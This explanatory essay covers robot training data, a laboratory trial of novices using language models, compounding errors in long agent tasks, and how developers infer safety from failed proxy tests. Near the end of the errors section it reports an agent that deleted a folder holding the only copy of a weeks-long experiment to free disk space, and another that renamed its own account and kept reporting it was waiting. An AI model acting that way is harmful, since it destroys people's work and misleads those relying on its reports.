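People write emails, manuals and forum posts in the course of ordinary life, and developers can collect them afterwards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020 (Lee, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026).

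Robots often learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and a developer trains a model on the recordings. According to an interview in Scientific American about the company Physical Intelligence, a task takes hundreds of demonstrations. Suppose there are 500, each lasting two minutes, and the software records ten movements a second. That makes 600,000 recorded movements. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 500,000 times as many. To record that many movements, one person would have to steer a robot day and night for about 950 years.

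This gives only a rough sense of scale, because a movement and a token don't carry the same amount of information, and developers can combine recordings of many tasks. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google also counts the need for large amounts of physical data among the main difficulties in robotics, and uses simulation to reduce that need.

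Developers can also start from a model that has already learned from text and images. In July 2023, Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to produce robot actions directly. Such a model can already recognize a banana, so the demonstrations mainly have to teach it how to pick one up. Recordings from one robot can also help with another. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that one of Google's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

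Touch may matter less than it seems. Physical Intelligence's robots inserted a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, after training on more video demonstrations. The roboticist in the Scientific American interview had expected a robot to need to sense force for both tasks. Pictures can show some of what a hand would feel, since a key that jams also stops moving. Such visual cues wouldn't help when the fingers hide the object or when the object breaks before it visibly bends.

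Some evidence also suggests that practice matters more than general ability. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into an index. Across 21 language models, those that were better at programming usually had higher robot ratings (rank correlation 0.81), as one would expect when models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 382 points higher than its programming scores predicted. On this index, a lead of that size multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about nine (10^(382/400)).

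Playground suggests that developers may have begun to train their models specifically to control robots, although public results can't confirm this. If so, much of the models' earlier weakness came from a lack of practice, and developers could reduce it with more training, even if nobody can explain in words how to do a task such as folding a shirt.

### What robots could do in November 2026

Google DeepMind and its partners tested a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into the right containers. One model tracked the workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

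This is real factory work, but the figure is hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't publish the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the robot failed once in 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it failed 100 times in 2,500, the true rate is probably between 95% and 97%. There is also no figure for people's error rate at the same job. If each attempt was a single bracket, someone would have to find the about 40 brackets a robot would get wrong in a shift of 1,000.

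Success with brackets also doesn't carry over to every other manual task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the model's other results. It closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept trash into a dustpan 52% of the time. Google's baseline model had never completed the toolbox or dustpan task.

Even tasks that seem nearly identical to people can differ greatly in difficulty for a robot. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the version from July, using five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Most of the difference is probably due to the robot having to line up the threads before screwing a bulb in.

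Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

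Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four of the ten tasks: playing the given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without moving a package. At the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts by all the models.

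The same model could work out a sum and show it on an abacus, but couldn't put a sock in a drum. A six-year-old would probably find the sock task easier. Apart from walking, the three tasks Astra never failed all involve rigid objects, whereas laundry changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

The test doesn't show how the models would do with a real robot. A simulator only approximates how cloth folds and water splashes, so it can make a task easier or harder than it would be in a real kitchen. The test also included only ten attempts per task, and a robot with a true success rate of 74% would succeed all ten times about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

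Results on real robots are lower, though the tasks are different. The robotics company XDOF gave Astra control of two-armed robots for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. In another test with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in computing.

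These numbers are changing quickly. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

### Written questions about laboratory work

Laboratory biology requires both written and manual skills, and it is possible to have one without the other. A biologist has to know why an experiment might have failed, but also keep samples clean and notice when cells look unhealthy.

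The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Of the 279 questions, 172 require images. Experts averaged only 21.1% on the other 107, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Leading models have outscored specialists on the test.

The experts' low score shows how difficult and specialized the questions are. It doesn't mean that the experts are bad at their work, where they can usually try something, look at the result and ask a colleague. The models' higher scores show that they have learned a lot of practical advice, including some that rarely appears in textbooks.

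But a written test can't measure tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because whoever wrote each question and its correct answer had already put the knowledge into words. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone could carry out the advice.

Models can clearly help beginners with written work of this kind. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

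### Novices in a real laboratory

Few earlier studies looked at people using models for hands-on laboratory work, and most of those were very short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, from the research organization Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

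Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The study had five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. The main outcome, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks that together model the production of a virus.

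| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: success rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence: average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence: actual success rate | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

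The main result is very uncertain because it is based on nine successes. The group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models would raise a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that models help at all is about 86%, and an average benefit much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

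The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make beginners competent at the whole sequence within eight weeks, though the models may still have made some difference. The gap between this result and Zhang's fourfold improvement suggests that success at on-screen tasks carries over poorly to a laboratory, although the studies differed in their tasks and measures.

The trial also can't show how today's models would perform, because participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only around the seventh week. In other ways the trial was easier than real work, since the laboratory was fully equipped and the researchers had simplified some tasks.

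### Is tacit knowledge the barrier?

The trial may show that manual skill remains a barrier that words can't remove. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach some skills better than text does, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants who used models became less convinced that the models were useful between the second and eighth weeks, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

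In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The laboratories had trained physicists and the published papers, but none succeeded using written sources alone. Those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even some laboratories with such contacts failed.

Others think tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than claimed, and the trial partly supports them too. Specialists traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, so the researchers expected beginners to find it difficult. But more than half of the group without AI models succeeded without a teacher. Collins' physicists had no videos and no model to question at every step. People may be able to learn a skill from video even if nobody can put it into words.

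But the beginners didn't pick up everything in the trial so easily. Although experts had underestimated them on this one task, they completed the core sequence about a third as often as the researchers had assumed, even without models.

Some of the failures weren't manual. Participants had particular trouble assembling DNA, for which models had to analyze genetic sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got these wrong. More accurate models could fix these written mistakes without improving anyone's manual skills, so tacit knowledge may not explain all of the gap between the written tests and the laboratory.

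The opposite reading is that models can increasingly supply the missing skill by coaching people through each step. The simulated robot with the cooking pot needed only one sentence of coaching. A beginner can photograph a dish of cells and ask whether they look healthy, much as an apprentice would ask a supervisor. This works if the model recognizes the problem and can describe what to do about it, even if the beginner couldn't have described either.

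The trial provides little evidence that this worked in 2025. About 60% of the participants with access to models uploaded images, but those who uploaded more images or used the models more overall were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. People who are struggling may ask for more help, though, which could hide a real benefit. The participants also had to decide when to take a picture, and a beginner may not realize that anything looks wrong.

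A better test of the two readings would randomly assign beginners learning ordinary, harmless laboratory skills to get help from a text-only model, a model that watched continuously through a camera and pointed out mistakes, or a human teacher. If beginners with the watching model did about as well as those with the teacher, and both did much better than those with text alone, the skill would be hard to write down but a model could still teach it. If only the human teacher made a large difference, tacit knowledge would remain a barrier even for a model that can see.

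## Why do small errors matter so much in long tasks?

In the laboratory trial, more than two thirds of the novices with models grew cells, but only about one in 20 completed the core sequence. A sequence can be much harder than any of its parts because a mistake in one part can spoil everything after it. This also applies to an agent that needs several hundred steps to write a program, even if each step is easy on its own.

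### How errors add up

The simplest formula for a long task assumes that it has n steps, that each step succeeds independently with probability p, and that the agent can't repair an error. The whole task then succeeds only if every step does:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its chance falls to 50% at about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99).

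| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

From each row to the next, the error rate falls to a tenth and the manageable task length grows tenfold. But the last two rows would look almost the same on a test of single steps.

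In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to add up. OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words at once with at least 80% success, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. If errors are independent, those lengths correspond to getting 99.99% and 99.81% of the words right, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points made the list 18 times longer.

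Repair changes the calculation. If the agent catches and fixes a share c of its errors in time, then

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of its steps leave an error behind. It then does as well as an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and fixes none of its errors.

One reason people and models find different tasks hard is that they differ in how often they catch and fix their mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeper types in 500 receipts and gets 1% of them wrong. Without corrections, the chance of a perfect ledger would be below 1%. But the total won't match the bank statement, so the bookkeeper goes back and looks for the mistakes. Fixing 95% of them raises the chance of a perfect ledger to 78%. A model that gets only 0.2% of the receipts wrong but never checks its work has a 37% chance. The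 job is fairly easy for the bookkeeper but harder for the model, even though the model makes a fifth as many initial mistakes.

### LeCun's argument

From at least March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks that language models had no future, using the formula that assumes errors are never repaired. In the slides for *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture at Harvard, e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that models that produce one token at a time are "doomed" and that only a major redesign would fix this. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

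If e were 1%, half of all answers would go wrong within 69 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. But the slide gives no value for e, and without one we can't use the formula to work out how long is too long. A model that writes 10,000 tokens and is right half the time needs an e of about 0.007%. LeCun's slides also listed mathematics, planning and tool use among such models' weaknesses. Models have since written a 199-page proof and finished software tasks that take a person a week.

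Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that LeCun's algebra is correct but assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. The last assumption is the easiest to challenge. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, an early reply, notes that a model can write down a wrong answer in its reasoning and then correct it. Miranda suggests testing whether a formula that allows for recovery fits better than LeCun's, especially when a checker such as Lean can reject a bad step.

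### A constant failure rate

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so the University of Oxford's Toby Ord used human working time instead. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying material:

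P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a person takes and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times as long as its horizon, or about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute.

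Ord's formula also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fitted METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. But Kwa and colleagues had found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. A constant failure rate predicts that it would be about three times shorter, so models were less reliable on short tasks than Ord's formula implies.

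People's results fit a constant failure rate even less well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would give about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

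P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would mean for a model and a person who both had a one-hour horizon.

| | Longest task with 80% success | Success on ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 19 minutes | 0.1% |
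| Models (k ≈ 0.6) | 9 minutes | 6% |
| People (k ≈ 0.37) | 3 minutes | 20% |

A person with the same horizon as a model would therefore do worse on short tasks and much better on long ones. Ord thinks it is deeply uncertain how short a task must be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of that length differ by a factor of 20.

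### Do people recover better?

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose a reason for the difference. They compared the 80% and 50% horizons, the task lengths at which a model or person succeeds 80% and 50% of the time. The 80% horizon was about 0.2 times the 50% horizon for leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, against 0.04 times for people. The 50% horizon grew 240-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, from four minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. They conclude that models have improved by making fewer errors per step, partly by using reliable tools, while how they get through a long task has hardly changed.

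They think models lack the habit of checking their own work. They asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practicing chess positions that can be won in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. The models could have tested the positions with a chess library their program had already loaded. A beginning programmer might struggle to code the movable pieces but would at least try the puzzles.

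In 2025, Ord raised another possible cause of the curves. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, but half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent completes 58% of the one-hour tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, it would complete about 1% of the eight-hour tasks. Instead it completes 25%, because it still succeeds on half of the easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within each task. Combining strong and weak human participants in one curve has the same effect.

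Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind, however precisely measured, can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. People may well be better than AI models at correcting themselves, but finding out requires looking at what happens inside a task.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues did this with a slower version of their adding task. The models received one word per turn and had to give the new total immediately, without written reasoning. They had the dictionary and exact instructions, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15.

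Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, which wouldn't have happened if each turn had the same small chance of error. To test whether earlier errors caused the drop, the researchers replaced some of the model's answers in the record of earlier turns with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, even though it only had to add one number correctly to the previous total, whether or not that total was right.

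A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Making the models larger didn't help. The largest models were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct record, but they got worse as the researchers added errors to the record.

Training models to reason did help. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer did just as well on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that don't reason, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect of earlier errors.

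Written reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length, though. Zhao had a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, do chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The first half of each 48-step chain was identical to a 24-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 attempts at the long ones, so p fell as n rose. Most of the drop came from having to find each number in a longer list, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the input. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it.

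Both experiments use artificial tasks, but agents doing realistic work show a similar pattern. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked at a computer's command line or analyzed biological data. In the software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

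These figures can't show how much of the jump the first error caused, because wrong steps would follow one another more often on harder tasks even if no error affected the next step. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues changed only the record of past answers, so it is better evidence that errors cause further errors.

### Steps are neither independent nor equally important

The formula pⁿ treats every step alike, which is clearly wrong. As a result, its estimate of the chance of success can be too low or too high.

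When errors cluster, more runs have none. At the rates Rahman and colleagues found for software, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, a run of average length, 28 steps, would have a 25% chance of containing none. If each step depends only on the one before it, the chance is 43%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

When an agent goes off course in a long task, it may not recover. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how close the model's input was to its length limit.

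Steps also differ in importance. A wrong adjective in a report does little harm, while a wrong assumption on page one can ruin it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes separate error rates for key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and every other token has a 0.001% chance. The whole answer will be correct 81% of the time. A 2,000-token answer with 40 key tokens would be correct 66% of the time, which is 81% squared, as the simple formula predicts. With only 25 key tokens, it would be correct 76% of the time. So unequal importance helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the task. This is plausible for an essay with one central argument, but less so for 500 unrelated receipts.

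Luck at each step also can't explain all the failures on METR's tasks, since GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of the tasks near its time horizon. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however carefully it checks its work, and the formula for repair doesn't cover such tasks.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration of what repair can do. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

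Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system asked for the same move at least three times and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. If p is 99.9%, a single agent per move would have practically no chance of getting a million moves right. With a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The system made every move correctly, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length.

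Few real tasks meet the conditions that made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps in advance. Each step was small enough that the model nearly always got it right, and the information needed for it fitted into a short prompt. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, though the aim was to test reliability.

The errors also had to be nearly independent. When the researchers tried the same 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. To keep errors independent, the system threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confusion. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting fails when a model prefers the wrong answer. On the car-wash question, for example, Qwen3-32B strongly preferred "walk", so more votes would only have made that answer more likely to win.

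Voting on each step also works much better than voting on the finished result. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on the final sum let models handle only slightly longer lists. Two long attempts are unlikely to produce the same result if each contains a different mistake, but two attempts at a single move usually match.

### Checking, restarts and teams of agents

Most work doesn't divide into a million identical steps, so agents need other ways to catch errors, and they rarely manage this alone. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a serious mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven. The 30.5% figure suggests that agents repair far fewer than nine in ten of their serious errors. It isn't the same as the share c in the formula, because the researchers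 didn't count small slips that left the agent on a path to the solution.

The type of task mattered more than the software that ran the agent. In software engineering, agents reasoning on their own overlooked the error in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failed test or an error message exposed the problem. At the command line, they usually noticed a problem but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute this to poorer feedback, which gave the agents no way to confirm a fix. A long programming task with good tests can therefore be easier for an agent than a shorter task without them.

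A separate checker can make up for some of the missing feedback. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to judge each step of a run, then had it choose the best of several complete attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the agent could take on tasks about twice as long with the same reliability (ln 0.818 / ln 0.902 ≈ 1.9). The gains were much smaller on software repairs, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on biological data analysis, from 50.1% to 53.2%. The benefit also depends on how well the checker spots mistakes, and six leading general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the software and command-line runs.

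Restarting helps when the agent can start from a correct result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result after step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short chain. But someone or something has to confirm that the result is correct, which may be the hardest part outside arithmetic.

Dividing a job among several agents doesn't guarantee that any of them will catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using Claude to read and label each one. The errors typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample included only failures, so it can't show how often teams catch errors and succeed.

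In another example, an agent working in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, without ever checking whether its message had reached the right person.

Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or rule that the agents would have followed again. The researchers expect more benefit from an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored.

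Neither a judge nor a restart can undo permanent damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

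## What does the mismatch mean for tests of dangerous capabilities?

A misread test result matters most when a company uses it to decide whether to release a model. Developers use proxy tasks to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They often reason that a model that fails the proxy can't do the harmful step, because the proxy is easier.

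A person who fails at an easy task will usually fail at a harder one too. Someone who can't swim a length of the pool won't swim the English Channel. But models miscount coffee mugs and also prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, so a model's failure at an easy task is much weaker evidence that it will fail at a hard one.

### Where developers rely on the inference

*Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and describes its usual form. Testers design proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do in order to cause the harm. They then show that the model can't do these tasks, even after training on them, and won't become able to while in use.

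*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. Developers who use the template rely on a difficulty ordering at two steps. They start with the "easiest" ways to cause harm, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't help with these probably can't help with harder ones. They then choose proxy tasks for each way of causing harm.

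OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, bases release decisions partly on what test results imply about a model's abilities. New frontier models take automated tests with thresholds that OpenAI set in advance. If a model stays below them, an internal safety group can decide without further testing that its abilities are neither High nor Critical. In cybersecurity, High means that a model could remove the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale attacks. Critical includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

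The same policy describes any one-time test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this conflicts with using a low score to rule out a danger, which requires an upper bound. OpenAI's reviewers can weigh other evidence and ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, but the policy doesn't require one.

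Anthropic used to ask whether each test could "rule out" or "rule in" a dangerous ability. It has put less emphasis on those labels since April 2026, when it published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, but it still uses the reasoning behind them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a test of designing RNA sequences as an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to design new biological sequences. If passing is necessary, a model that fails the test lacks the ability.

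### Whose difficulty ordering?

The inference depends on the model's own difficulty ordering, but test designers usually use the human ordering because they know it. Goemans and colleagues set thresholds by how well people at different skill levels, such as a technical non-expert or a cybersecurity apprentice, would do. An expert at OpenAI sorted hacking puzzles by whether they required high school, college or professional knowledge.

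Ranking tasks by how hard they are for models, rather than for people, still isn't enough if "easier" only means that more models pass. Suppose 60 of 100 models pass a proxy and 40 can do a harder task. The proxy is easier by this measure, but the 40 models that failed it could be the same 40 that can do the harder task. To infer from a failed proxy that a model can't do the harder task, we need to know that models that can do the task rarely fail the proxy.

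It is safe to assume that a model that fails a proxy task can't do the dangerous step it stands for when the proxy task is part of the step. For example, a model that can't write a working program can't write one that does damage. The assumption is much less safe when the model could reach the same result another way. Test designers know the routes that people take, but a model might use one that no person would have the patience for, and it might never need the skill that the proxy measures.

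### What a failure is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can do the harmful step. Models that can do it still fail the proxy 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as misreading a picture. Models that can't do it fail the proxy 80% of the time.

| | Fails the proxy | Passes the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the harmful step (30%) | 6% | 24% |
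| Can't do the harmful step (70%) | 56% | 14% |

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model can do the step after it fails the proxy is

P(can | fails) = 6 / (6 + 56) ≈ 10%

Failing the test cuts the chance from about 30% to about 10%. A 10% chance might be acceptable for a model that could give bad tax advice, but it is high for one that could help start an epidemic. Passing the test would instead raise the chance to 24 / (24 + 14) ≈ 63%.

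If the questions have leaked into the training data, models that can't do the step might pass 60% of the time. A pass would then raise the chance that a model can do the step from 30% to only 24 / (24 + 42) ≈ 36%. A failure would also be less reassuring, because models that can't do the step would fail only 40% of the time. The chance after a failure would be 6 / (6 + 28) ≈ 18%, compared with 10% without the leak.

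The most important number is the share of capable models that fail anyway, here 20%. If it were zero, a failure would prove that the model can't do the step. If it were 50% and the other numbers stayed the same, a model that failed would have a 21% chance of being able to do the step. Evaluators rarely know this share, and they can't infer it from how hard people find the tasks.

### OpenAI's simulated networks

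OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant*, the safety document for a fast model from 2026, reports how four models did on 13 scenarios in which they had to attack a simulated network. A model had 16 tries at each scenario and passed if at least one succeeded. All four models passed eight of the scenarios. The table shows one of those eight, Medium Command and Control, and the five scenarios that at least one model failed.

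| Scenario | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Command and Control | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Medium Command and Control | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Firewall Evasion | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Leaked Token | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| EDR Evasion | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| CA/DNS Hijacking | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

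GPT-5.5 Instant passed the medium scenario but failed the basic one in all 16 attempts, even though the medium scenario is an expanded version of the basic one with more steps. The basic version is an obvious proxy for the medium one, and an evaluator who ran only the basic version would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the medium one.

This could be luck, though the evaluator would have been wrong either way. If the model had a 10% chance of success on each try at both scenarios, it would fail all 16 tries at a scenario about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶) and succeed at least once the other 81%. The table doesn't give the number of successful tries, so it can't show whether luck explains the result.

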